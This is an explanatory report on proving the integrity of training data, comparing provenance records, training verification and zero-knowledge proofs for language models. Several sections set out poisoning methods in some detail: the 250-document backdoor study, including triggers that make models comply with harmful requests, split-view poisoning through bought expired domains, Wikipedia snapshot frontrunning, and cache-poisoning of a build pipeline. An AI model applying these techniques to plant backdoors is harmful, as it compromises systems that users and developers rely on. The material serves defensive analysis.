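One method requires the developer to commit to a random seed before training, so that the developer can't pick a convenient one afterwards. Another uses the fact that models temporarily fit recent examples too closely. If the developer claims to have trained on file 400 of the corpus at a certain point, a copy of the model saved soon afterwards should do unusually well on text from that file. The methods caught all the attacks known from earlier research on verifying training.

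This test is good at exposing data that the company claimed to use but left out. It is much weaker at detecting secret additions, because a model trained on all 1,000 files plus some poisoned data will still show the expected signs for all 1,000. Liu and Sharma (2026) confirmed this weakness in *Training Witnesses* when they compared the method with their own.

The Witnesses system records the whole training run and spot-checks it. At every step, it adds a signed entry to a chain, containing a hash of the data batch and fingerprints of the model before and after the step. Hashing billions of parameters thousands of times would be slow, so each fingerprint records only the weights' positions along a fixed set of directions. Someone who changed the weights between two steps would have to alter many of them at once to keep the fingerprint the same.

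The software also repeats a random 1% of steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. If each step has a probability p of being checked, someone who falsifies k steps escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 falsified steps and less than 1% for 500. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning.

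Those tests spread the changes evenly over the run. By the same arithmetic, a cheater who put all the false training into a single step would have only a 1% chance of being spot-checked. A verifier worried about this could demand more frequent checks, which would slow the training.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. At the largest size, training on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can also search the record for a particular piece of text but, as with a Merkle proof, the search finds only exact matches.

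The weakest part is the attestor. The company controls the computer that runs the software, so the system hides its signing program in deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma have to assume that nobody can copy, imitate or change this program, which they describe as an engineering trade-off. A determined company with good engineers would have ample opportunity to try. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program and provide stronger security, but it would require much more computation.

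### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The proof discloses neither the model nor the data, and it relies on mathematics rather than on a chip maker or a hidden program.

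The developer first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment works much like a hash, but it lets the developer later prove facts about the contents without revealing them. The developer then expresses every calculation in a training step as equations between whole numbers, and proves that it has values that satisfy all of them.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the two main techniques used in these proofs. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which each result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier test a sum through rounds of random questions. Each round halves the remaining problem, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. For other operations, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Checking a proof typically takes seconds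 or less, but producing one is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value.

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, which handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several later systems. The largest, Kaizen (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters, and a full training run has thousands of steps or more.

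Researchers were able to prove training steps for larger models by limiting the proof to fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small add-on. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved these steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the proof doesn't cover the base model's own training. Xia and colleagues, who include one of zkLoRA's developers, put the time at two to four minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

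Most of these systems prove that a developer used some committed dataset, but not that it was the one the developer advertised. Two projects from 2025 address this:

- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a dataset and a data policy. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a sample that the policy doesn't allow, exceeds a quota or skips a step. For the example corpus, a quota could limit the share of forum posts.
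- Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, connect a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, such as a hospital's patient records. They don't prove each training step, which lets them produce a proof in less than a second. In exchange, they offer only a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the claimed data. That guarantee doesn't by itself exclude other data.

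Xia and colleagues list the first of these systems as taking 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step of 2,048 tokens, on two to four GPUs. If a token averages four bytes, one pass over the example corpus would take about 120 million steps. Proving them one after another would take at least 65 years, even though the training is only for an add-on rather than a whole model.

Liang and colleagues' system proves how a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses, but it does not prove how the model was trained. They report a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, a total they calculated from measurements of the proof's separate parts. An auditor could choose a passage from the example corpus and see whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. If it did, this would suggest that the model had trained on the passage, but the same text could have come from another source.

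According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing proof methods would make training a leading model about 500,000 times as expensive. They also object that the proofs work with whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions, so a valid proof describes only an approximation of the training that took place.

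One proposal combines commitments with spot checks. Before training, the company developing the model would publish Merkle roots of its dataset and starting weights, along with a hash of the model's design. During training, the GPUs would hash intermediate results, and a device belonging to the auditor would record the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose training steps at random, and for each one the company would repeat the calculation and prove, in zero knowledge, that it matches the published hashes and the recorded traffic. The traffic record is meant to stop the company from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

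The plan would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and a working version could be ready in about three years. Apart from some measurements of individual parts, these figures are projections. The plan lists 13 open problems. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or designs that activate only some of a model's parameters for each token, and many leading models now use both.

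### The approaches compared

| | What users must trust | Reported cost | Largest reported test | Can the data stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Chip maker, log operator, verifier | Under 8% more training time | Fine-tuning, about 2 billion parameters | Yes |
| Sentry | The person training the model | 5% to 13% of data-loading time | 50,000 images; hashing a model of 1.6 billion parameters | Not from that person |
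| Witnesses | A scrambled signing program | Up to 19% more training time | Full training, 2 billion parameters | Yes, but ruling out omissions requires access to the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Cryptography | About 15 minutes per step | Tens of millions of parameters | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Cryptography | About 1,000 times the step itself | Single steps, 13 billion parameters | Yes |

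The overheads were measured on different hardware and tasks, so they are comparable only by order of magnitude. Methods that add only a few percent of overhead require users to trust a chip, a program or a person. The method that avoids this trust is far too slow for training a language model from scratch.

The best choice depends on whom the company needs to convince. If it only fears tampering by outsiders, it can check the corpus's signature as the data loads, as Sentry does. If it rents machines from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust, a TEE addresses that risk. If a regulator suspects the company itself, a TEE in the company's own building is weaker evidence, and the regulator would want spot checks that the company can't predict. In each case the evidence links the model to the hash of the corpus, but even a model with flawless evidence will have learned from any poisoned data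 in the 1,000 files.

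## What do these records prove about a dataset's integrity?

Suppose a company buys the example corpus and receives a signed manifest, a provenance record for each step and a bill of materials (BOM). These records support several specific claims about the data, but none of the records shows that the data is safe to train on. Each claim depends on trusting a different party.

### Six claims about the corpus

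| Claim | Supporting record | Whose word the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unchanged since signing | Hashes in the signed manifest | The signer's, for the original list of hashes |
| The team published them | Signature, certificate and log entry | The login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority |
| A stated process made them | Provenance records and in-toto links | The platform that signed the records |
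| The list of inputs is complete | Provenance records, or a BOM marked "complete" | The platform for the files it observed, the team for the rest |
| The descriptions are true | BOM | The BOM's author |
| The content is harmless | None | Nobody can vouch for this |

Once the company has the genuine manifest, it can check for itself that the bytes are unchanged. It has to trust someone else for the other claims. The claim about inputs is particularly weak because even SLSA's highest build level doesn't guarantee a complete list of them.

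A dataset can pass every automatic check even when its description is false. If a vendor sold a team scraped forum posts as licensed news articles, the records would still correctly show that the vendor published those bytes, that nobody altered them later, and how the team's programs processed them.

A signed scan result is the closest thing to a record that a dataset is harmless. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post about a recent attack, recommends attaching vulnerability scans to software as separate attestations, and the team could do the same with a scan for poisoned text. The attestation would show that a particular scanner examined the corpus and flagged nothing, so its value would depend on how well that scanner detects poisoned text.

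### 250 documents among 500 million

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 web pages, each with ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The crawler collects all of them, and they get past the spam filter and deduplication. They make up 0.00005% of the corpus's 500 million documents and appear in at most 250 of its 1,000 files.

Every record about this corpus is accurate. The crawler's operator hashed the pages after the attacker wrote them, so the hashes match. The platform signs an accurate record of each step, the in-toto check finds no unexpected files, and the team's signature is valid. The poisoned corpus therefore passes verification, and it would fail if a colleague removed the attacker's 250 pages without signing a new manifest.

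Manual spot checks would hardly help. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read about 1.4 million for a 50% chance.

### The study behind the number

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The 2025 paper tested a fixed number of documents instead.

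The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

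Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

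The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. It took no more poisoned documents to attack the largest models than the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The example corpus is about the same size, with roughly 250 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token. The poison's share is higher by tokens than by documents because the poisoned documents were longer than the corpus's average document.

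Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

- They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.
- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.
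- They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

These results also suggest why nobody could certify documents as harmless one by one. A hundred such documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did, so the danger of each depends on what else is in the corpus.

In the study, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether it would get past a team's filters. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

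Later work complicates the result. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that planted poison in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This poison shifted a general preference and had no trigger, so backdoors may behave differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far it has been trained, so the figure of 250 is unlikely to apply to every model and stage of training.

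Other findings favour the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites follow-up studies in which poisoned content got into realistic web-crawl pipelines, and in which the trigger did not have to appear in the training data. Searching the corpus for suspicious phrases might therefore find nothing.

The exact number of documents an attacker needs makes little difference to what the records prove. Even 25,000 documents would be only 0.005% of the example corpus, and every hash would still match.

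### Trust moves to the attestor

In the example above, the poison gets through even though all the records are true. An attacker who compromises the party that signs the records can also produce misleading ones. Cesarano and Monperrus base their main criticism of SLSA and in-toto on this risk.

Nobody can check a model by repeating its training and comparing hashes, so users have to rely on a signed statement about the training run. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto move the problem from the artifact to the attestor without solving it. An attacker who takes over the training cluster or the signing service could poison a model and still supply a valid chain of attestations.

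The argument is weaker for datasets because someone else can repeat many of the steps exactly. But it still applies to steps that nobody can repeat, such as the original crawl and human labelling, and to repeatable steps that nobody checks.

### LiteLLM and a better example

Cesarano and Monperrus's example is LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The malware stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a compromised build pipeline that added malicious code to its own output and signed that output as usual.

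The company gives a different account in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which says early evidence suggests that the attackers bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, trace the theft of the upload credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the pipeline. They say that the team had not pinned the scanner's version, so the pipeline picked up a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials that the scanner could read.

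If this account is right, provenance could have helped in the LiteLLM case. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attestations let users notice when a release did not come from a project's usual workflow. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for this only after the attack, so its users had no reason to be suspicious of a missing attestation.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Users of the company's official container image were unaffected because that image specifies exact versions of its components. Similarly, a training job that requests the example corpus by its manifest hash would reject a replacement, but one that requests the "latest" version might accept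 it.

An attack seven weeks later fits Cesarano and Monperrus's argument better. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 package files belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the malware spread to packages from other organisations, including the AI company Mistral. SLSA describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a misconfigured job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
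2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the project's release job later used.
3. During the release, the malicious code read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages.

The attestations correctly identified the repository, workflow and build machine, so a user who checked every field would still have accepted the malware.

SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which malware had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project agrees that the signatures were valid but says the provenance did not meet Level 3, because the build platform did not isolate builds from each other or prevent them from accessing the signing identity. It says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

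The example corpus would face the same risk if its filtering jobs shared a cache. An intruder in one job could leave poisoned documents in the cache, and the next job would include them in its output, which would get a genuine signature.

### Depending less on one attestor

Users always have to trust some platforms, so SLSA's approach is to choose a few, examine them carefully, and then automatically check the many artifacts they produce. A buyer of the example corpus would then rely on one well-defended platform instead of everyone with access to the team's storage, but a successful attack on that platform would affect everything it signs.

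Separate builders can limit the damage. If each stage of the pipeline runs on its own machines with its own signing identity, an intruder in the filtering stage can't sign for the mixing stage. LiteLLM planned a similar remedy, with separate environments for its releases, its security scans and its two kinds of tests. According to SLSA, isolation between builds would have stopped the poisoned cache at TanStack.

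The team could also require several attestors to agree. SLSA describes "rebuilders", independent parties that build the same software on their own machines. The poisoned cache at TanStack would not have reached them, and their clean copies could have exposed the malicious ones. This works only if the parties don't share compromised software.

Public logs can expose a stolen identity, but only if the owner recognises which entries are wrong. At TanStack, the entries for the malicious packages listed the usual workflow, but both of the jobs that published them had ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. A data team could set a similar alert for signatures from jobs that failed or that nobody had scheduled.

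Another party can repeat any deterministic step and compare the results. For training, which isn't deterministic, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest measuring how much honest runs differ and checking whether a repeated run falls within that range. They call the method promising but say it doesn't yet exist for the largest models. A backdoor from 250 documents might also change a model too little for such a test to detect.

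Checking all these records takes a lot of work, so SLSA has a format for a summary that a verifier signs after doing the checks. Users then have to trust the verifier as well as the original attestors.

All these measures make it more likely that the records are honest, but they don't remove poison that was already in the inputs.

### Which attacks can the records stop?

The table covers six attacks on the example corpus. The software examples come from SLSA's list of known attacks and research demonstrations.

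| Attack | Software example | Best control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering in storage | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file | Signed manifest, checked just before training | Users skip the check, or the attacker has stolen the signing login |
| Swapped download | Package mirrors: a researcher ran mirrors that could have served malicious packages | A hash or signer's identity obtained separately from the download | The user accepts any "latest" version |
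| Malicious insider | SushiSwap: a contractor added code that redirected cryptocurrency | Two-person approval of code and settings, with records signed by the platform | Two insiders cooperate, or a platform administrator is the attacker |
| Compromised filter | SolarWinds: malware altered the program during the build | Isolated runs, and a repeat with independently written software | The fault was already in the version that the team approved |
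| Dishonest supplier | SpySheriff: a producer sold malicious software as protection against spyware | The supplier's signature on the delivery | The supplier signs bad data |
| Poison at the source | No close match | None, though records help to trace the poison later | The poison passes every check |

The records work best when the attacker has to change something after an honest party has hashed it. They are less useful against insiders and compromised filters, which can alter the data before the platform signs the output. A dishonest supplier's signature mainly helps after the purchased dataset turns out to be poisoned. The supplier can't easily deny having delivered those exact bytes, so the team has evidence for a legal claim.

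Data poisoned at its source requires other defences. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering data before training and looking for backdoors in the finished model. A team can also use more trustworthy sources, but this would exclude much of the web.

Fine-tuning data is easier to protect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that an attack on the later stages of training requires access that ordinary web users don't have. A team can limit who contributes to a small fine-tuning dataset and require a signature from each contributor. Some risk remains because developers often get this data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate those contractors.

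### Finding affected models after a discovery

Chaudhuri and colleagues divide supply-chain security into preventing tampering and tracking dependencies. Tracking lets people react quickly when a component turns out to be bad, and it is the only one of the two that helps when the source material was poisoned from the start. Software engineers faced a similar task with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java component. Some programs included Log4j through as many as twelve layers of other components, so their owners first had to find out whether the programs used it.

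A signature on LAION-5B would have been equally valid with or without the child sexual abuse material found in the dataset in 2023. The 1,008 instances were about one in five million of its image-caption pairs. Developers had already used LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion and other widely used image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate withdrawing these models because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

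If researchers identified the 250 poisoned pages two years after the example corpus came out, good records could support a search for affected models.

1. The team hashes the cleaned text of each page and looks it up in its list of document hashes, which shows which versions of the corpus contain it.
2. It searches provenance records for every dataset or model whose inputs include the manifest hash of one of those versions.
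3. It repeats the search for each result, to find fine-tuned models, merged models and other descendants.
4. The owners of those models test them, retrain them or withdraw them.

The search in step 2 takes extra work because a model's provenance record can list the corpus among its inputs, but the corpus's own record can't list models that didn't exist when it was written. Somebody has to collect the records of all the models and index them by the datasets they used. A company can do this for its own models, but a search across companies works only if developers publish their records.

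Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that disclose only the necessary facts, such as that a model derives from a particular dataset, and keep the rest of the training process secret. They expect that regulators or customers will eventually have to require some of this disclosure.

Compressing or converting a model can also break its chain of provenance. Developers often compress a finished model so that it needs less computing power to run, or convert it to another format. The new file has a different hash, but people often keep using the old name. A search for the original hash will miss the new file unless the person who made it recorded where it came from.

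Even a complete search only identifies programs or models that might be affected. A program can contain Log4j without running the flawed part, and a model can descend from the example corpus without having the backdoor, perhaps because its developer had filtered out the poisoned pages. A bigger problem is that the search won't find a model if its developer left the corpus out of its list of inputs, so a recall depends on those lists being complete.

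Such records would have let cooperative developers quickly identify which of their models were affected by the illegal images in LAION-5B, but they would not have revealed those images any sooner.

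## Why do the methods break down for content crawled from the web?

The encyclopedia dump and the purchased dataset each came from one publisher, who could have signed it. The web crawl has no such publisher. Its earliest hashes are the ones the crawler computes, so checking them can't reveal that an attacker changed a page before the crawler arrived.

### What a web page lacks

| | Software package | Web page |
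|---|---|---|
| Signature | The publisher or build platform can sign each release | The site's owner signs nothing that a visitor can pass on |
| Version | A number identifies one release | An address leads to whatever is there today |
| Content | Stays the same within a version | Can change at any time, or from one visitor to the next |
| Maintainer | A known project can fix faults and warn users | Often nobody, and a stranger can take over a lapsed address |

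A software team can protect itself from a bad update by requesting one exact version of a library, but a data team can't request an exact version of a web page. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a crawl's sources can change their content, format or availability without any "version event" that would alert the pipeline. A crawling service can also change how it removes duplicates without telling anyone. The Coalition for Secure AI wants exact version identifiers and checksums for every source, but a data team can supply them only for its own copy of a web page.

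### Buying part of a dataset

Many image datasets list a web address and caption for each image instead of including the image itself, because billions of images cost a lot to store and copyright or privacy rules may forbid copying them. Each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described an attack on such lists. They called it split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content at the same address.

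1. The attacker downloads the public list and looks for domain names whose owners have let their registration lapse.
2. The attacker buys the domains that host the most listed images per dollar.
3. The attacker puts poisoned images at the listed addresses.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the poisoned images with the original captions.

In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups from two data centres found no record of it.

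| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
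| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because some had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset.

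The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker buys its expired domains, so the researchers bought six such domains from each dataset and logged requests to count downloads. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and at least half of its requests to the domains were for those images. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. CC-3M was at least four years old by then, but people still downloaded it at least 29 times a month. The researchers served no images and offered to return any domain that its owner had lost by accident, but nobody contacted them.

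To test whether so little poison would matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They replaced only images at web addresses that an attacker could have bought, and left the captions unchanged. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make an image-safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

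Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC-3M they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 175 million images had changed within about five months of release. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the domains involved, and none looked malicious. Their search ended in 2022, so it does not cover later years.

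The example corpus contains the text itself, so all its users get the same documents. If the team published only a list of URLs for copyright reasons, its users would face the same attack. The team's own crawler is exposed either way, because it may visit a domain that a stranger bought the week before.

### Editing an encyclopedia just before the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, doesn't require the attacker to own anything. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But Wikipedia asks people to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

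In 2022 the English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. Because the speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, an attacker could predict when a program would copy article *i*:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start time of the new snapshot, which Wikipedia announces, and the part in brackets is how long the program took to reach the article in the last one. Wikipedia doesn't publish that delay, so the researchers worked it out from the exact time of every edit, which Wikipedia does publish, and which edits the last snapshot included.

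"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article within about an hour before it was copied into a snapshot. About 32% of the reversals in the paper's data took longer than that. With the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would have entered the snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

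These figures are calculations from past data, and no articles were edited to test them. Limits on how fast one person can edit would make it hard to poison 6.5% of all articles. But the calculations allow for only one attempt per article, and a patient attacker could try again. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents, as in the study with 250, would need to poison far less than 6.5%.

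A publisher's signature on the dump wouldn't help, because the vandalised article is part of the genuine snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of the day. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes raises the share of bad edits that moderators have undone from 50% to 90%. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch.

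The researchers told Wikipedia about the attack, and staff acknowledged the weakness. Even if Wikipedia changes nothing, a data team can download the dump, wait a few days, and drop any article whose copied version an editor has since reverted. The provenance record for this step should list the edit history as an input.

### Why harmless changes fail a hash check

Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainer defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The download program hashes whatever it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker replaced the image.

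Requiring matching hashes discards many good images. The researchers had an original copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a user who required a match would have kept a third of the dataset. The other 1.8 million images still online had changed, which can happen when a site crops, resizes or re-encodes its pictures.

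A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes give little protection against deliberate tampering.

Web pages would probably do worse than images, because many pages insert a new date, advertisement or list of recent articles on each visit. The team could hash only the article's text, but then a new version of the program that extracts the text could change the hash of an unchanged page.

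Some dataset publishers have acted on the advice, and by the paper's 2024 revision, six of the ten datasets came with SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Hashes help only if people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

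Other publishers have not followed. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs that its publisher still distributes as a list of addresses. The download program checks that each image has arrived complete and continues until it has exactly 100,000. This check catches broken files and error pages, but it would apparently accept an intact image that had replaced the original. *ScatSpotter* (2024) is a small collection of photographs whose makers distribute the images themselves under an identifier computed from their content, so any change produces a new identifier. This works for a publisher who has the right to share the files.

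Carlini and colleagues have no comparable defence for a general crawl. A crawler has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to spot bad edits, and a legitimate update can change a page completely. They suggest accepting content only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. That might work for a widely shared photograph, but it would exclude any article published on only one site.

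### Why an encrypted connection is no proof

A crawler can't use a saved HTTPS exchange to prove to others what a site sent, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The TLS protocol encrypts the traffic, and the site presents a certificate for its domain name. But after the opening exchange, the site and the crawler share the same secret keys, and the site uses one of them to compute the checksum that protects each message. The crawler has that key too, so it could write any page and compute a valid checksum for it. The crawler can rely on the checksum because it knows that only the site had the other copy of the key, but nobody else can tell whether the page came from the site or the crawler.

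TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that adds a witness, called a notary, to the connection. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains that it works without the site's permission or any changes to the site. In one mode, the visitor and the notary each hold part of the key and carry out the encryption together, so the visitor can't forge a reply alone. In the faster proxy mode, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a record of it. The notary then signs an attestation that other people can check later.

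The witness has to be present during the connection, so nobody can produce such a proof for a page that a crawler fetched last year. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) also stresses that later readers must trust the notary, who could have colluded with the visitor to invent the whole exchange. Readers can reduce this risk by requiring attestations from several independent notaries. To reduce the same risk, Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that divides the witness's role among several parties.

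TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for fetching a 2 KB response:

| Connection | Shared key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

The shared-key mode also makes the crawler upload about 30 MB before each connection starts. With one connection per page, 500 million pages would require 15 petabytes of uploads, 15,000 times the size of the example corpus. Proxy mode avoids this upload. At one second per page, 1,000 simultaneous connections could fetch 500 million pages in about six days. But in proxy mode the site sees the notary's internet address instead of the crawler's, and it may block data-centre addresses.

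These measurements come from a development version, and TLSNotary had a first beta by November 2026. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes a shortcut that keeps the overhead independent of the response's length if the visitor reveals the whole response, which a crawler of public pages could do. The protocol works only with TLS 1.2, an older version that most sites still accept. In May 2026, the roadmap of PSE, which develops TLSNotary, listed TLS 1.3 support as paused.

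Much of this effort goes into hiding private data from the witness, which is unnecessary for public pages. TLSNotary itself recommends a less demanding method for public data, in which the connection passes through the witness. For a crawl, this is hardly different from asking a second organisation to fetch the page and sign what it received.

Even a perfect proof would show only which domain sent the page. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the expired domains they bought, and an attacker could do the same. A poisoned page sent from such a domain would then have a valid proof that it came from the listed address.

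### Credentials on individual items

The remaining way to get evidence from the source is for publishers to sign what they publish. A proposed web standard would let a site sign whole pages, but archivists would need the signatures to stay trusted for much longer than the design allows. For images and video, publishers can already use C2PA credentials, which a camera, editing program or image generator attaches to each file along with the file's hash.

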